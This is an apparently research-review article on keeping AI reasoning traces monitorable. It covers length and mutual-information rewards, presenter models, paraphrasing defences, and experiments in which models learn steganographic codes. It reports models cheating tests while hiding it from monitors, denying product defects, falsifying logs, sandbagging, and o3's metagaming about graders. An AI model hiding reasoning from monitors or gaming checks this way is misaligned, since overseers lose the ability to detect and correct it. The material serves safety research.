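Skaf and colleagues' word bans are a closer comparison, since penalising Chinese words in an English trace effectively bans certain strings. But the Chinese words usually have ordinary English equivalents. If the model swaps one for the other, as the multiplication model swapped a symbol for a word, it does what the developer wanted, and a monitor that reads English can follow the trace at least as well as before.

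Some requirements that seem to concern only presentation penalise truthful reasoning traces. If a company shows raw traces to users, it has to make them comply with its usage policies. But a model asked about a dangerous chemical may recall details in its trace before deciding to refuse. Baker and colleagues warn that training the trace to comply could also hide harmful intentions. User ratings create a similar pressure, even when users see only a summary of the trace, if the summary affects which response they prefer.

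| What earns the reward | Can the model admit to cheating and keep the full reward? |
|---|---|
| Writing in one language | Yes |
| Avoiding listed words | Yes, if other words will do |
| Writing a short trace | Yes, if the admission adds little length |
| Complying with usage policies | Depends on the policy and how the grader applies it |
| Pleasing users | Only if users don't mind what they read |
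| Not triggering a monitor for cheating | No |

Developers can put pressure on the reasoning trace without scoring it. In its training runs, OpenAI used the monitor's flags to decide which faulty tasks to repair. Repairing these tasks removes the cheats the monitor detects but leaves the ones it misses, which further training may reinforce. Baker and colleagues found no sign of this effect but thought it was possible.

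### Penalties for length

Developers also reward short traces, because long ones are slow and expensive. The effect on oversight is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. But when Xiong and colleagues allowed longer responses during training, the gains in monitorability sometimes shrank even though the model performed better. Longer traces have room for more useful information but may not contain it.

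In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write less while answering graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA. A length penalty applied only when every attempt at a question was right:

penalty = (length − median length) / (maximum length − median length)

Attempts at or below the median length lost no points. If the median was 600 tokens and the longest attempt was 1,000, a correct 800-token attempt lost 0.5 of the 1 point it had earned.

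After 200 training steps, the median trace had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. The researchers combined Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 ratings for legibility and coverage into one score by multiplying them and taking the square root. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on the AIME mathematics competition.

These losses are small considering that the model had cut two-thirds of its text. Accuracy fell more, at least in mathematics, from 78% to 59%. The model apparently left out steps that it needed as well as steps that a reader needed. It also followed instructions about how to write its trace somewhat more often, about 6% of the time compared with 3% before, even after an adjustment for length. A model that can control its trace more easily may also be better able to hide things there.

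### Rewarding informative traces

If penalising an honest trace teaches concealment, a developer could instead try rewarding traces that help the monitor. According to Anwar and colleagues, *Reasoning under pressure* (2025), by MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, found only limited and inconsistent gains from rewarding the monitor's accuracy. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little information about how to change its trace. Rewarding accuracy also requires developers to know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to label.

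Their own method needs neither a monitor nor labels. It rewards mutual information, the amount that a trace reveals about the output. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁ to z_n, each followed by an output o₁ to o_n. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

The first term is the log probability of the output after its own trace. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each of the n traces, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two attempts with one-token outputs, and the first output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is 0. Generic text that could come before any output therefore gets no reward, however well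 written it is.

The model could raise its average reward by making its most informative traces even more informative. To prevent this, the method caps the reward at the 75th percentile within each group of attempts. Attempts above the cap all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative traces.

To keep the model from earning this reward with a private code, Anwar and colleagues also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given trace. They compare the model in training, π_θ, with the model they started from, π_ref:

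D = E[(π_θ(o | x, z) / π_ref(o | x, z) − 1)²]

The average is over outputs from the starting model. Suppose that after the words "I will write a general function", the starting model writes a general function 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. If training reverses these figures, D is 0.9 × (0.1/0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9/0.1 − 1)², or about 7.1. The limit on D in the main coding experiment was 0.4. Training can exceed the limit temporarily, but the penalty then gets stronger.

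A model that conceals its cheating can become more monitorable in two ways. It can keep cheating but disclose it in the trace, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can write a different trace that leads to an honest solution, which they call replacement. The reward favours neither, and the constraint allows both because it doesn't fix which traces the model writes. The outcome probably depends on which behaviour already occurs often enough for training to reinforce. If the model almost never cheats openly but sometimes solves the problem properly, replacement is easier.

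### How much the method recovers

Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the model they had trained to write shorter traces. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark that wasn't part of the training, it recovered only 23.6% while keeping 72.5% of the savings.

A harder test used a small Qwen model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. It mostly wrote code that passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning traces rarely revealed this. The table shows the effect of the mutual-information reward with and without the constraint.

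| Model | Runs that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating the monitor catches | Other runs it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, incorrect code replaced much of the cheating, and the monitor raised many more false alarms. The constraint reduced both problems, but the results depended heavily on its strength. Loosening the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 raised the average false alarm rate to 14.9%, with large differences between runs.

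The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all runs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. If the model had cheated less but the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, about 26% of runs would have contained undetected cheating. So roughly 59 points of the 68-point fall came from less cheating, and the other 9 or so from better detection.

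The researchers checked how the behaviour had changed by swapping traces between the models. The original concealing model solved 12.0% of the problems with its own traces and 47.6% with the retrained model's traces. The retrained model solved 48.2% with its own traces, but did no better than the original when it had to continue from the original's traces. Retraining had therefore improved the traces and hardly changed how the model turned a trace into code. This is good evidence of replacement. It also means that the text affected the outcome even in a model whose monitor caught almost none of its cheating, which the simplest version of the masking view wouldn't predict.

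Another experiment gives clearer evidence that training can reveal a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues recreated a customer-support model from Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026). Training on invented documents had taught the model to deny product defects, and further documents had described a monitor that reads its reasoning. The model's reasoning became harder to monitor, even though no reward or penalty had ever applied to its traces. At first, it denied known defects in 55.6% of relevant runs, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After training with the mutual-information reward and the constraint, it denied defects in 24.5% of runs, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The share caught rose just as much in scenarios where the model was deceptive both before and after this training, so the gain didn't come only from the model giving up the denials that were hardest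 to catch.

That experiment also shows that concealment can develop without a penalty on the trace, though perhaps not in every model. When the researchers tried the same documents on two other models, one learned to deceive but not to hide its reasoning, and the other didn't learn to deceive.

The method also helped with models that nobody had trained to conceal anything. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, a model distilled from R1 gave unsafe responses about as often after the training as before (22.8% compared with 21.9%). But a monitor reading part of the trace became better at predicting which responses would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 61.3% to 66.1%, which is still far from reliable.

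Longer training can make the traces wordy. On a set of ethical judgements, the average trace grew from 33 sentences to 61 after 50 steps and to 109 after 100. After seeing this growth, the researchers chose to report the results at 50 steps. A developer who added a length penalty would be training the model to shorten traces that the method tends to lengthen.

The mutual-information reward is higher when the trace and the output are more closely linked, even if a person can't follow the text. The constraint helps preserve the meanings that traces already have, so the method should work best on a model whose traces were readable to begin with. A developer could reasonably add a language reward to keep the words ordinary while the mutual-information reward keeps them informative, but Anwar and colleagues didn't test this.

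### Leaving the trace alone and training a presenter

Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on the reasoning trace, even if the resulting model is slower or less capable. They call this loss a "monitorability tax". Users who want something presentable could read a summary written by a separate model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more thorough separation in 2024. One model reasons, and a second model with its own weights, the presenter, reads the trace and writes the answer. Graders see only the answer, so the pressure to sound polite, confident or harmless falls mainly on the presenter, and training rewards the reasoning model less for a presentable trace. A third model can paraphrase the trace before the presenter reads it, to disrupt any code hidden in the exact wording.

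The separate weights are there because training a single model on its answers can also change its reasoning traces. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only the output led a model to obscure its reasoning, including on tasks it hadn't trained on.

In comments on LessWrong, the user abramdemski, who had discussed the idea with Kokotajlo, calls it a great science experiment but doubts that it makes sense as a safety method for deployed systems. If the trace reveals deception, developers can't train against it without making the trace unreliable as evidence. They could discard the model, but they would have a financial incentive to explain the problem away. The reasoning model also learns to produce whatever thoughts help the presenter succeed. If deceptive answers score well, those thoughts may include how to deceive, and some of that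 skill could survive later attempts to remove it.

Kokotajlo's supporters can reply that seeing the deception is still better than not seeing it. abramdemski agrees that a lie detector that works only sometimes is worth having. They disagree more about what developers would do with the result.

According to the same comments, training on outcomes may reinforce patterns in the text that influence the model but that people can't perceive, and a grader that rewards readable traces would miss them too. A paraphraser could remove these patterns, but only if it varies the wording enough and isn't itself susceptible to them. A developer could also target the patterns directly by penalising the model when paraphrasing its trace changes its answer.

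*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that requiring a fixed output format hurts accuracy mainly when the format applies during the reasoning, and that letting a model reason freely before formatting its answer avoids the loss. On tasks that models already got right more than 90% of the time, the format did no harm in either case. This suggests that leaving presentation until afterwards needn't make answers worse, but the result concerns accuracy when the same model reasons and formats the answer, and doesn't show whether a monitor would catch more cheating if a separate model wrote the answers. Testing that would require training both a reasoner-presenter pair and a single model on tasks with known loopholes, then comparing how often a monitor catches cheating in each setup.

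## Experiments on reasoning hidden inside readable text

When Skaf and colleagues banned certain strings, their models switched to substitutes that a person could still follow. A person would have more trouble noticing a reasoning trace that reads as ordinary English about one subject while the model uses its wording to work on another, and a reward for readability would give that trace the highest score.

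### Three behaviours with similar names

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three behaviours that other papers often group together. Suppose a model has to track a coin through ten flips while it writes a soup recipe.

- To hide a message, the model takes a list of the coin's positions from the prompt and works it into the recipe. It conceals information but calculates nothing.
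- In encoded reasoning, the model works out each position itself and records it in a private notation, with no recipe around it. A reader can't follow the notation but can see that it is there.
- In steganographic reasoning, the model works out the positions while writing the recipe, and details of the recipe are its only record of where the coin is.

Other papers use these terms differently. Skaf and colleagues called their models' substitutes steganographic, but by these definitions the substitutes are closer to encoded reasoning. All three behaviours also differ from leaving the real reason out of the trace, because even a better reader could not find an omitted reason in the text.

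A readability reward lowers the score for encoded reasoning, but it doesn't affect hidden messages or steganographic reasoning if the surrounding text reads well.

### Why readability pressure could push either way

If training on answers pushes a model towards a private notation, a readability reward penalizes that notation but not a covert code written in good English. Schulz shares this worry, but expects that if a monitor flags only certain topics, the model may instead invent new ways of discussing them. Schulz also expects strange language to appear before covert codes, because a covert code must also read as plausible text.

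But the extra burden is also a reason to think readability pressure helps. If a model can't write in code and keep the text plausible at the same time, penalising undisguised code leaves it with plain reasoning. A strict style also leaves fewer choices of wording in which to hide anything.

A simple count shows how much room those choices provide. Suppose a trace has ten places where the model could write either "so" or "therefore". That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the trace, all with the same meaning and the same readability score. A reader who knew the code could use them to tell apart 1,024 messages, enough for any three-digit number. In general, k choices among m equally good options can carry

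k · log₂ m

bits. If a style guide settles seven of the ten choices, 3 bits remain, enough for eight messages. The model could no longer hide a three-digit number, but it could easily record whether it means to cheat, which takes 1 bit.

Real text could hide much more information than this. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, estimated the entropy of a small Llama model's answers to mathematics questions at 521 bits per answer, with answers averaging 807 characters. In principle, a perfect code could hide that much without making any wording more common than usual. Some of the 521 bits come from choices about what to say rather than how to say it, and a model would have to learn an extremely efficient code to use them all.

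### The first experiment and the paraphrasing defence

The idea that a model might hide reasoning steps in its wording goes back at least to a 2022 forum post by Ray. Roger and Greenblatt tested it by teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly. For example, a user might say they were born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out that the election was in 1972 and remember who won.

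When the researchers trained the model to answer immediately, it matched the user's views 54% of the time. They trained other copies to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." These copies matched the user's views 80% of the time. Copies that began with a random sentence from the same list did no better than those that answered immediately, so the improvement came from the code rather than the extra words.

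This shows that a fluent, harmless-looking sentence can hold an intermediate result that the model needs. It is weak evidence that models would develop such a code on their own, because the code stored only one result, the researchers taught it with 2,000 worked examples, and two of the six training runs still failed to learn to use it accurately.

Roger and Greenblatt also tested a defence. If a code depends on exact wording, a second model can disrupt it by paraphrasing the text before the first model reads it again. The paraphraser should be a weaker model, so that it can't read the code and pass it on. To test this, they wrote programs that hid random messages in answers, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the messages. They estimated how much information got through as

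C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂((2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f))

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is the share of messages that arrive intact. If 5% of 30-bit messages survive, C is about 1.2 bits per answer.

After paraphrasing, almost every code carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per 1,000 characters. At that rate, a model would need more than 3,000 characters to hide a three-digit number. The programs were probably better at hiding messages than the models of the time, which makes the result more reassuring.

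Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of mathematical working but lowered the quality of answers to open-ended requests by 8%. Some choices are also hard for a weaker paraphrasing model to change. If a programmer could call two functions in either order, the order can encode one bit of hidden information, but the paraphraser may not know whether swapping them would break the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest enforcing coding standards that remove such options. That kind of readability pressure would reduce the room for hidden information.

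A developer could also use a paraphraser during training. Schulz points out that if the trace drifts into a private language, the paraphraser will garble it and the model's answers will get worse. This pushes the model towards ordinary language more directly than a style score does, because its answer depends on whether the paraphraser can restate its reasoning accurately. But the model might learn a code that survives paraphrasing, as a pair of models did in an experiment by Mathew and colleagues. Schulz therefore suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably wasn't relying on a code that the paraphraser removes.

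In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid information in the pattern of reasoning steps, such as what kind of step came next, rather than in the wording. Across four families of models, these codes survived paraphrasing better than codes based on keywords, and the traces remained just as useful for reasoning. But a paraphraser designed with such strategies in mind removed much of the hidden information.

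### Teaching models to calculate under cover

In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, the hidden reasoning was one step long. Schulz and colleagues tested whether models could learn to hide a longer calculation. They gave each model an ordinary request, a calculation to hide, and a rule for recording intermediate results in its answer. They turned off the model's separate reasoning trace and looked for the hidden calculation in the answer, because a model might be able to hide a calculation but lack enough control over its trace to do it there. A monitor then rated how suspicious the text looked.

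In the main reinforcement learning experiment, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had to track a value with two states, like the coin, over five steps. Its reward rose with encoding accuracy, the share of intermediate values the researchers could correctly decode from the text, and fell if the text looked suspicious.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps, with near-perfect accuracy on both. Steganographic reasoning stalled at 69% accuracy after 760 steps, even though the text had become as inconspicuous as the monitor's scale allowed. The hidden-message runs had the same penalty for looking suspicious, so the penalty doesn't explain the failure.

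The 69% also overstates how well the hidden calculation worked. The model recorded the first value correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. A model that got two values right and guessed the other three would average (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 70%. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first values internally and then wrote them down, which amounts to hiding a message. To get the later values right, it would have had to read its own hidden record and calculate the next value from it. Letting the model design its own code didn't help.

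Reinforcement learning can fail simply because a model never happens to try the right behaviour, so the researchers also fine-tuned six models on finished examples that already contained the code. The table compares the results for ordinary cover text.

| Method | Hidden messages | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | Several models succeeded | GPT-5.5 succeeded | No clear success |
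| Reinforcement learning | About 100 steps | Almost immediate | Stalled at 69% |
| Fine-tuning on finished examples | 300 to 2,100 steps | 200 steps or fewer | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 cases, not learned in the other 5 |

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) found a similar split using prompts alone. Claude Opus 4.5 could hide eight given digits in an answer to an everyday question without error. But when models had to solve a problem and hide the working, none did better than when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it failed to solve covertly, and no problem showed the reverse pattern. Hiding given numbers, one of the two skills that covert reasoning requires, did improve from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

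### When the cover text is convenient

Schulz and colleagues got a very different result when the visible task was a packing problem. The model had to try several combinations of items and report the best. It could choose combinations that suited the hidden calculation without making the visible answer look odd.

With this cover, the same Qwen model went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy on a hidden nine-step calculation within about 20 training steps. GPT-5.5 managed a 24-step calculation from instructions and examples alone. It gave the right hidden answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written steps and 50% for guessing. The other eight models failed.

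These runs rewarded the model for every intermediate value, which ordinary training wouldn't do. When the researchers rewarded only the final hidden answer, the 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30. The larger model also began recording the intermediate values without being rewarded for it, presumably because the record helped it reach the answer. The prompt had described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one.

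The models that succeeded seem to have relied on the hidden record. When the researchers changed one recorded value after the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error into later values.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hiding a calculation in ordinary prose is difficult because the model has to read the last hidden value, update it, encode the new one and continue a sensible sentence, all in one pass through its layers. In the packing problem, the visible task requires no work at the places that carry the code, so the model can use its computation there for the hidden task. They didn't test this explanation directly.

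### What this means for readability pressure

For long calculations in ordinary prose, these experiments favour the view that training models to reason readably protects their reasoning. Encoded reasoning was by far the easiest of the three behaviours for models to learn, and a readability reward penalises it. The obvious way around the penalty is steganographic reasoning, but a readability reward doesn't encourage that, and the 35-billion-parameter model couldn't learn it in ordinary prose even when rewarded directly for it.

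The protection is weaker when a trace is full of arbitrary choices. Transcripts of AI agents contain many of these, such as variable names, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors look closely at them. A reward that accepts any sensible variable name can't detect whether the name carries information. A reward for readable text also wouldn't stop a model from using a code like the one in the packing problem, where the text was already innocuous.

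Hidden calculation is difficult, but that also gives little protection against brief decisions, such as a decision to cheat. A model needs only 1 bit to record such a decision, and models learn to hide messages quickly.

Schulz and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on what current models can learn, because they explained the codes and rewarded their use. However, they ran reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models and tested the leading models only with prompts. In the packing problem, only the more capable models succeeded at the harder versions. Hiding reasoning in readable text could therefore become easier as models improve, and readability scores wouldn't show the change.

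### Paraphrasing as a test

Developers can also use paraphrasing to check whether an existing model relies on a code. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes such a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had another model paraphrase 10,000 traces that had led to correct math answers. It then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the version from before reasoning training) on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. If the originals contained a useful code and paraphrasing removed it, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two did about equally well.

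A simpler test would be to paraphrase the trace while the model is still reasoning. But unfamiliar text might distract the model and lower its accuracy even if it uses no hidden code. Just asking Claude to divide its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy by 7%.

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, with 11,000 mathematics traces and a paraphraser that repeated less of the original text. The two copies had very similar scores on the 2025 AIME competition. The company concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematics traces. It tested a snapshot taken after most of the reinforcement learning, not the final model, but expected the final model to give the same result.

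Anthropic had also tried to keep the reward from depending on the traces' content, so the test provides little evidence about a model trained with a strong readability reward.

### Why finding no difference may not be reassuring

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that either result of this test is ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may be no code, or a code may have survived paraphrasing and reached both copies. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, it may have lost a code, or the paraphraser may have damaged the ordinary reasoning.

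They demonstrated this with codes they had planted. A model learned to summarize loan applications in a way that covertly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. With the code, the model was always right. The researchers tried two codes in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, such as whether the summary interpreted the same facts favorably or unfavorably. The table shows how often the model was still right after paraphrasing.

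| Where the code was | Mild paraphrasing | Aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser, which used an adapted version of Anthropic's original instructions, fully disrupted only one of the six codes. The aggressive one did better against codes in formatting and wording but damaged the content of 16% of summaries. In one case it turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half", and in another it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither did much against codes in the meaning, since a paraphraser that preserves the meaning has to preserve those codes too.

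The test could also miss a code if the base model doesn't learn it from 10,000 or so examples, because then neither copy would benefit from it. A developer could check for this by comparing the copy trained on the original traces with the model that wrote them. If the copy does much worse, it may have failed to learn something important.

Paraphrasing may also remove only part of a code's usefulness. If it removes a fifth, a difference of 1 percentage point between the copies could mean that the code is worth 5 points.

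These objections don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 uses a code. Anwar and colleagues taught their codes by example, and codes that emerge from reinforcement learning may be more fragile. Loan summaries also allow more choice about what to say than mathematical working. The Opus 4.6 result is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't depend heavily on a fragile code in punctuation or word choice when it does mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about codes in the meaning of the text, or about hidden decisions that don't affect mathematics scores.

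### Defining steganography by who can use the text

Many approaches look for text that seems abnormal, but nobody has a reliable sample of normal traces to compare it with. Anwar and colleagues instead define a text as steganographic if it helps a reader who knows the code more than it helps a similarly capable reader who doesn't. They call the difference the steganographic gap. If readers are judged by accuracy, it is

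gap = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A₁ and A₀ are the accuracy of the model that wrote the text, with and without access to it, and B₁ and B₀ are the same for the outside reader.

They tried this on a model trained to track a coin using four codewords. Its trace raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same trace raised accuracy by 37 points for a model that knew two of the codewords, a gap of 15 points, and by only about 4 points for a model that knew none, a gap of about 48.

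The definition doesn't depend on how the text looks, so a fluent paragraph can have a large gap, and gibberish has none if it helps nobody. In the loan experiment, all six codes produced gaps of at least 27 points, including the two hidden in the text's meaning, which paraphrasing had missed.

A code that any capable reader can interpret doesn't count as steganographic. In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning and penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for applicants it should reject and positive ones for those it should accept. An untrained model could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. But in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) that inspired this one, much longer training turned an obvious tone into a private code that the original model couldn't use as well.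 This code hid a message rather than a calculation, and it developed without anyone teaching it.

The gap also depends on what the reader is trying to find out. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in a trace but left the numbers alone, an outside reader could still use it to answer mathematics questions but became much worse at spotting remarks in which the model wrote that it was being tested. Testing only whether traces help with mathematics could therefore miss information that matters more for oversight.

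### What a better test would need

To measure the gap in a real reasoning model, testers need an outside reader that is about as capable but hasn't learned the code. The version of the model from before reinforcement learning is an obvious choice, but it may do worse just because it is less capable or unfamiliar with the style. In the loan experiment, the outside reader got only 48% of decisions right for one formatting code. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it rewrote the summaries in its own style before answering, which removed much of the apparent gap. Testers should therefore try several readers and give them time to think, because a gap that remains with the most capable readers is better evidence of a code.

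The questions should concern specific dangers, such as whether the model plans to cheat or where it has hidden a flaw in a program. Testers also need to replay the traces somewhere the model can't do real damage. The hidden information has to affect what the model does during the test, so the test would miss an instruction to wait until next month. It might also miss a hidden code if the model that wrote it realises it is being tested and deliberately answers badly.

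Paraphrasing could still be useful in such a test if the testers first planted known codes, confirmed that the paraphraser removed them, and checked that it left the content of ordinary traces intact. Another option is to train the paraphraser to reveal hidden information instead of erasing it. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a paraphraser for shrinking the gap in the coin task without changing the original model's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the traces more useful to the outside reader.

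Researchers could also measure the gap in a matched experiment on readability pressure. If the pressure drives reasoning into covert codes, the gap should be larger in the copies trained with the readability reward, even though their traces are easier to read. If the pressure helps words keep their ordinary meanings, the gap should be smaller in those copies.

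## What has been seen in deployed models

Released models get far more training than most of the models in these experiments, so they are useful for spotting slow changes in how traces read. The causes of those changes are hard to identify, because companies don't release matched copies of a flagship model, and the data, the rewards and the amount of training usually all change at once between versions.

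### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case of a reasoning trace drifting from ordinary English. OpenAI had argued since 2024 against training the trace to suit user preferences, so o3 was probably under less pressure to keep its trace readable than R1 or Mistral's models were.

The best-known feature of o3's traces is their strings of words like "disclaim" and "illusions". In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant cites research that found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in web text. These words were more common when the model answered science questions than in tests of scheming, which is a reason to doubt that they were a code for scheming. They don't look like an efficient shorthand either. Another participant points to a trace that repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times.

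In March 2026, OpenAI described a study with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study examined a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. During it, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever the model took to be checking or grading its work. The model also came to use "Redwood", presumably after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception, testing or alignment. Across five tests of misaligned behaviour, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

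Repetition such as "disclaim disclaim" is easy to spot. The researchers found the words with shifted meanings only through extensive reading by hand, because words like "scoreboard" are ordinary English. A language consistency reward would have given those sentences a full score, and so would most graders of fluency. This is a problem for the view that readability training protects reasoning, because mild readability pressure most easily corrects the drift that readers would have noticed anyway. But supporters of the masking view can't attribute the shifts to readability pressure, because that pressure was light when the meanings shifted. A monitor that sees enough context can also often work out what "watchers" means.

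The same traces also showed the model reasoning more often about grading or oversight outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests would run later. Developers badly want to know about this kind of reasoning, which the researchers call metagaming. Over the capabilities training, the share of traces in alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. Longer traces don't explain the broader rise in metagaming, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the traces stayed about the same length while metagaming became steadily more common.

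The safety training that followed included imitation training that acted directly on the trace, according to a participant in the same LessWrong discussion who worked on the research. That makes the comparison before and after safety training interesting, though hardly clean.

| Test | Traces with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
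| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

In the log test, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have learned to stop writing about who was checking. OpenAI was still working on distinguishing these explanations. The model did not stop such writing everywhere, because metagaming more than doubled in the second test. In a third test, where the model faced an impossible coding task, the metagaming rate fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

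These tests are designed to provoke such reasoning, which was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Later models may not be independent cases. Participants in the LessWrong discussion suspect that OpenAI began training some GPT-5 models on o3's traces, which would pass on the odd vocabulary. One participant quotes the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That share is about 34 times as large but still small, and the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English.

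Claude's tidy traces have the same problem when used as a comparison. According to the discussion, Anthropic applied reinforcement learning directly to traces until the Claude 4.5 models, and those models still learned from the traces of earlier ones. Both Claude and o3 had some direct training on the trace, of different kinds and at different stages, so comparing them doesn't show how a model under pressure differs from one free of it, or how a naturally tidy model differs from a naturally messy one.

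### When graders saw the traces by accident

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see models' reasoning traces. These accidents are somewhat like natural experiments, because nobody chose the affected models for how their traces looked. A change in the traces afterwards would therefore be some evidence about the effect of grading.

OpenAI built a system to detect training on reasoning traces, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders had access to the trace as well as the answer. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, gives two main reasons for that conclusion. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and monitorability on OpenAI's own suite of evaluations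 stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models had, and the grading didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the traces sound.

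The reviewer at Redwood mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% comes from what the measurements could have missed. Graders that saw the trace disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as graders without the trace disagreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If differently prompted graders disagree 3% of the time, this comparison would miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace.

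One per cent sounds negligible, but the training runs are enormous. Redwood supposes, for the sake of a rough bound, that GPT-5.4 Thinking trained on ten trillion tokens. If the trace changed the verdict on 1% of the 1.5% of trajectories affected, then

0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁹

or 1.5 billion tokens would have received a score that depended on the trace. Redwood thinks this could be more than in almost any research on how fast reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't tighten the bound.

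Redwood's main worry is that the training may have taught the models to leave out a specific kind of remark. Suppose 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a power-seeking goal, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to omit such mentions and change nothing else, and its monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer gives a rough 3% chance that the training taught the models to suppress remarks like this. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful action, but developers would have lost an early sign of what it was inclined to do.

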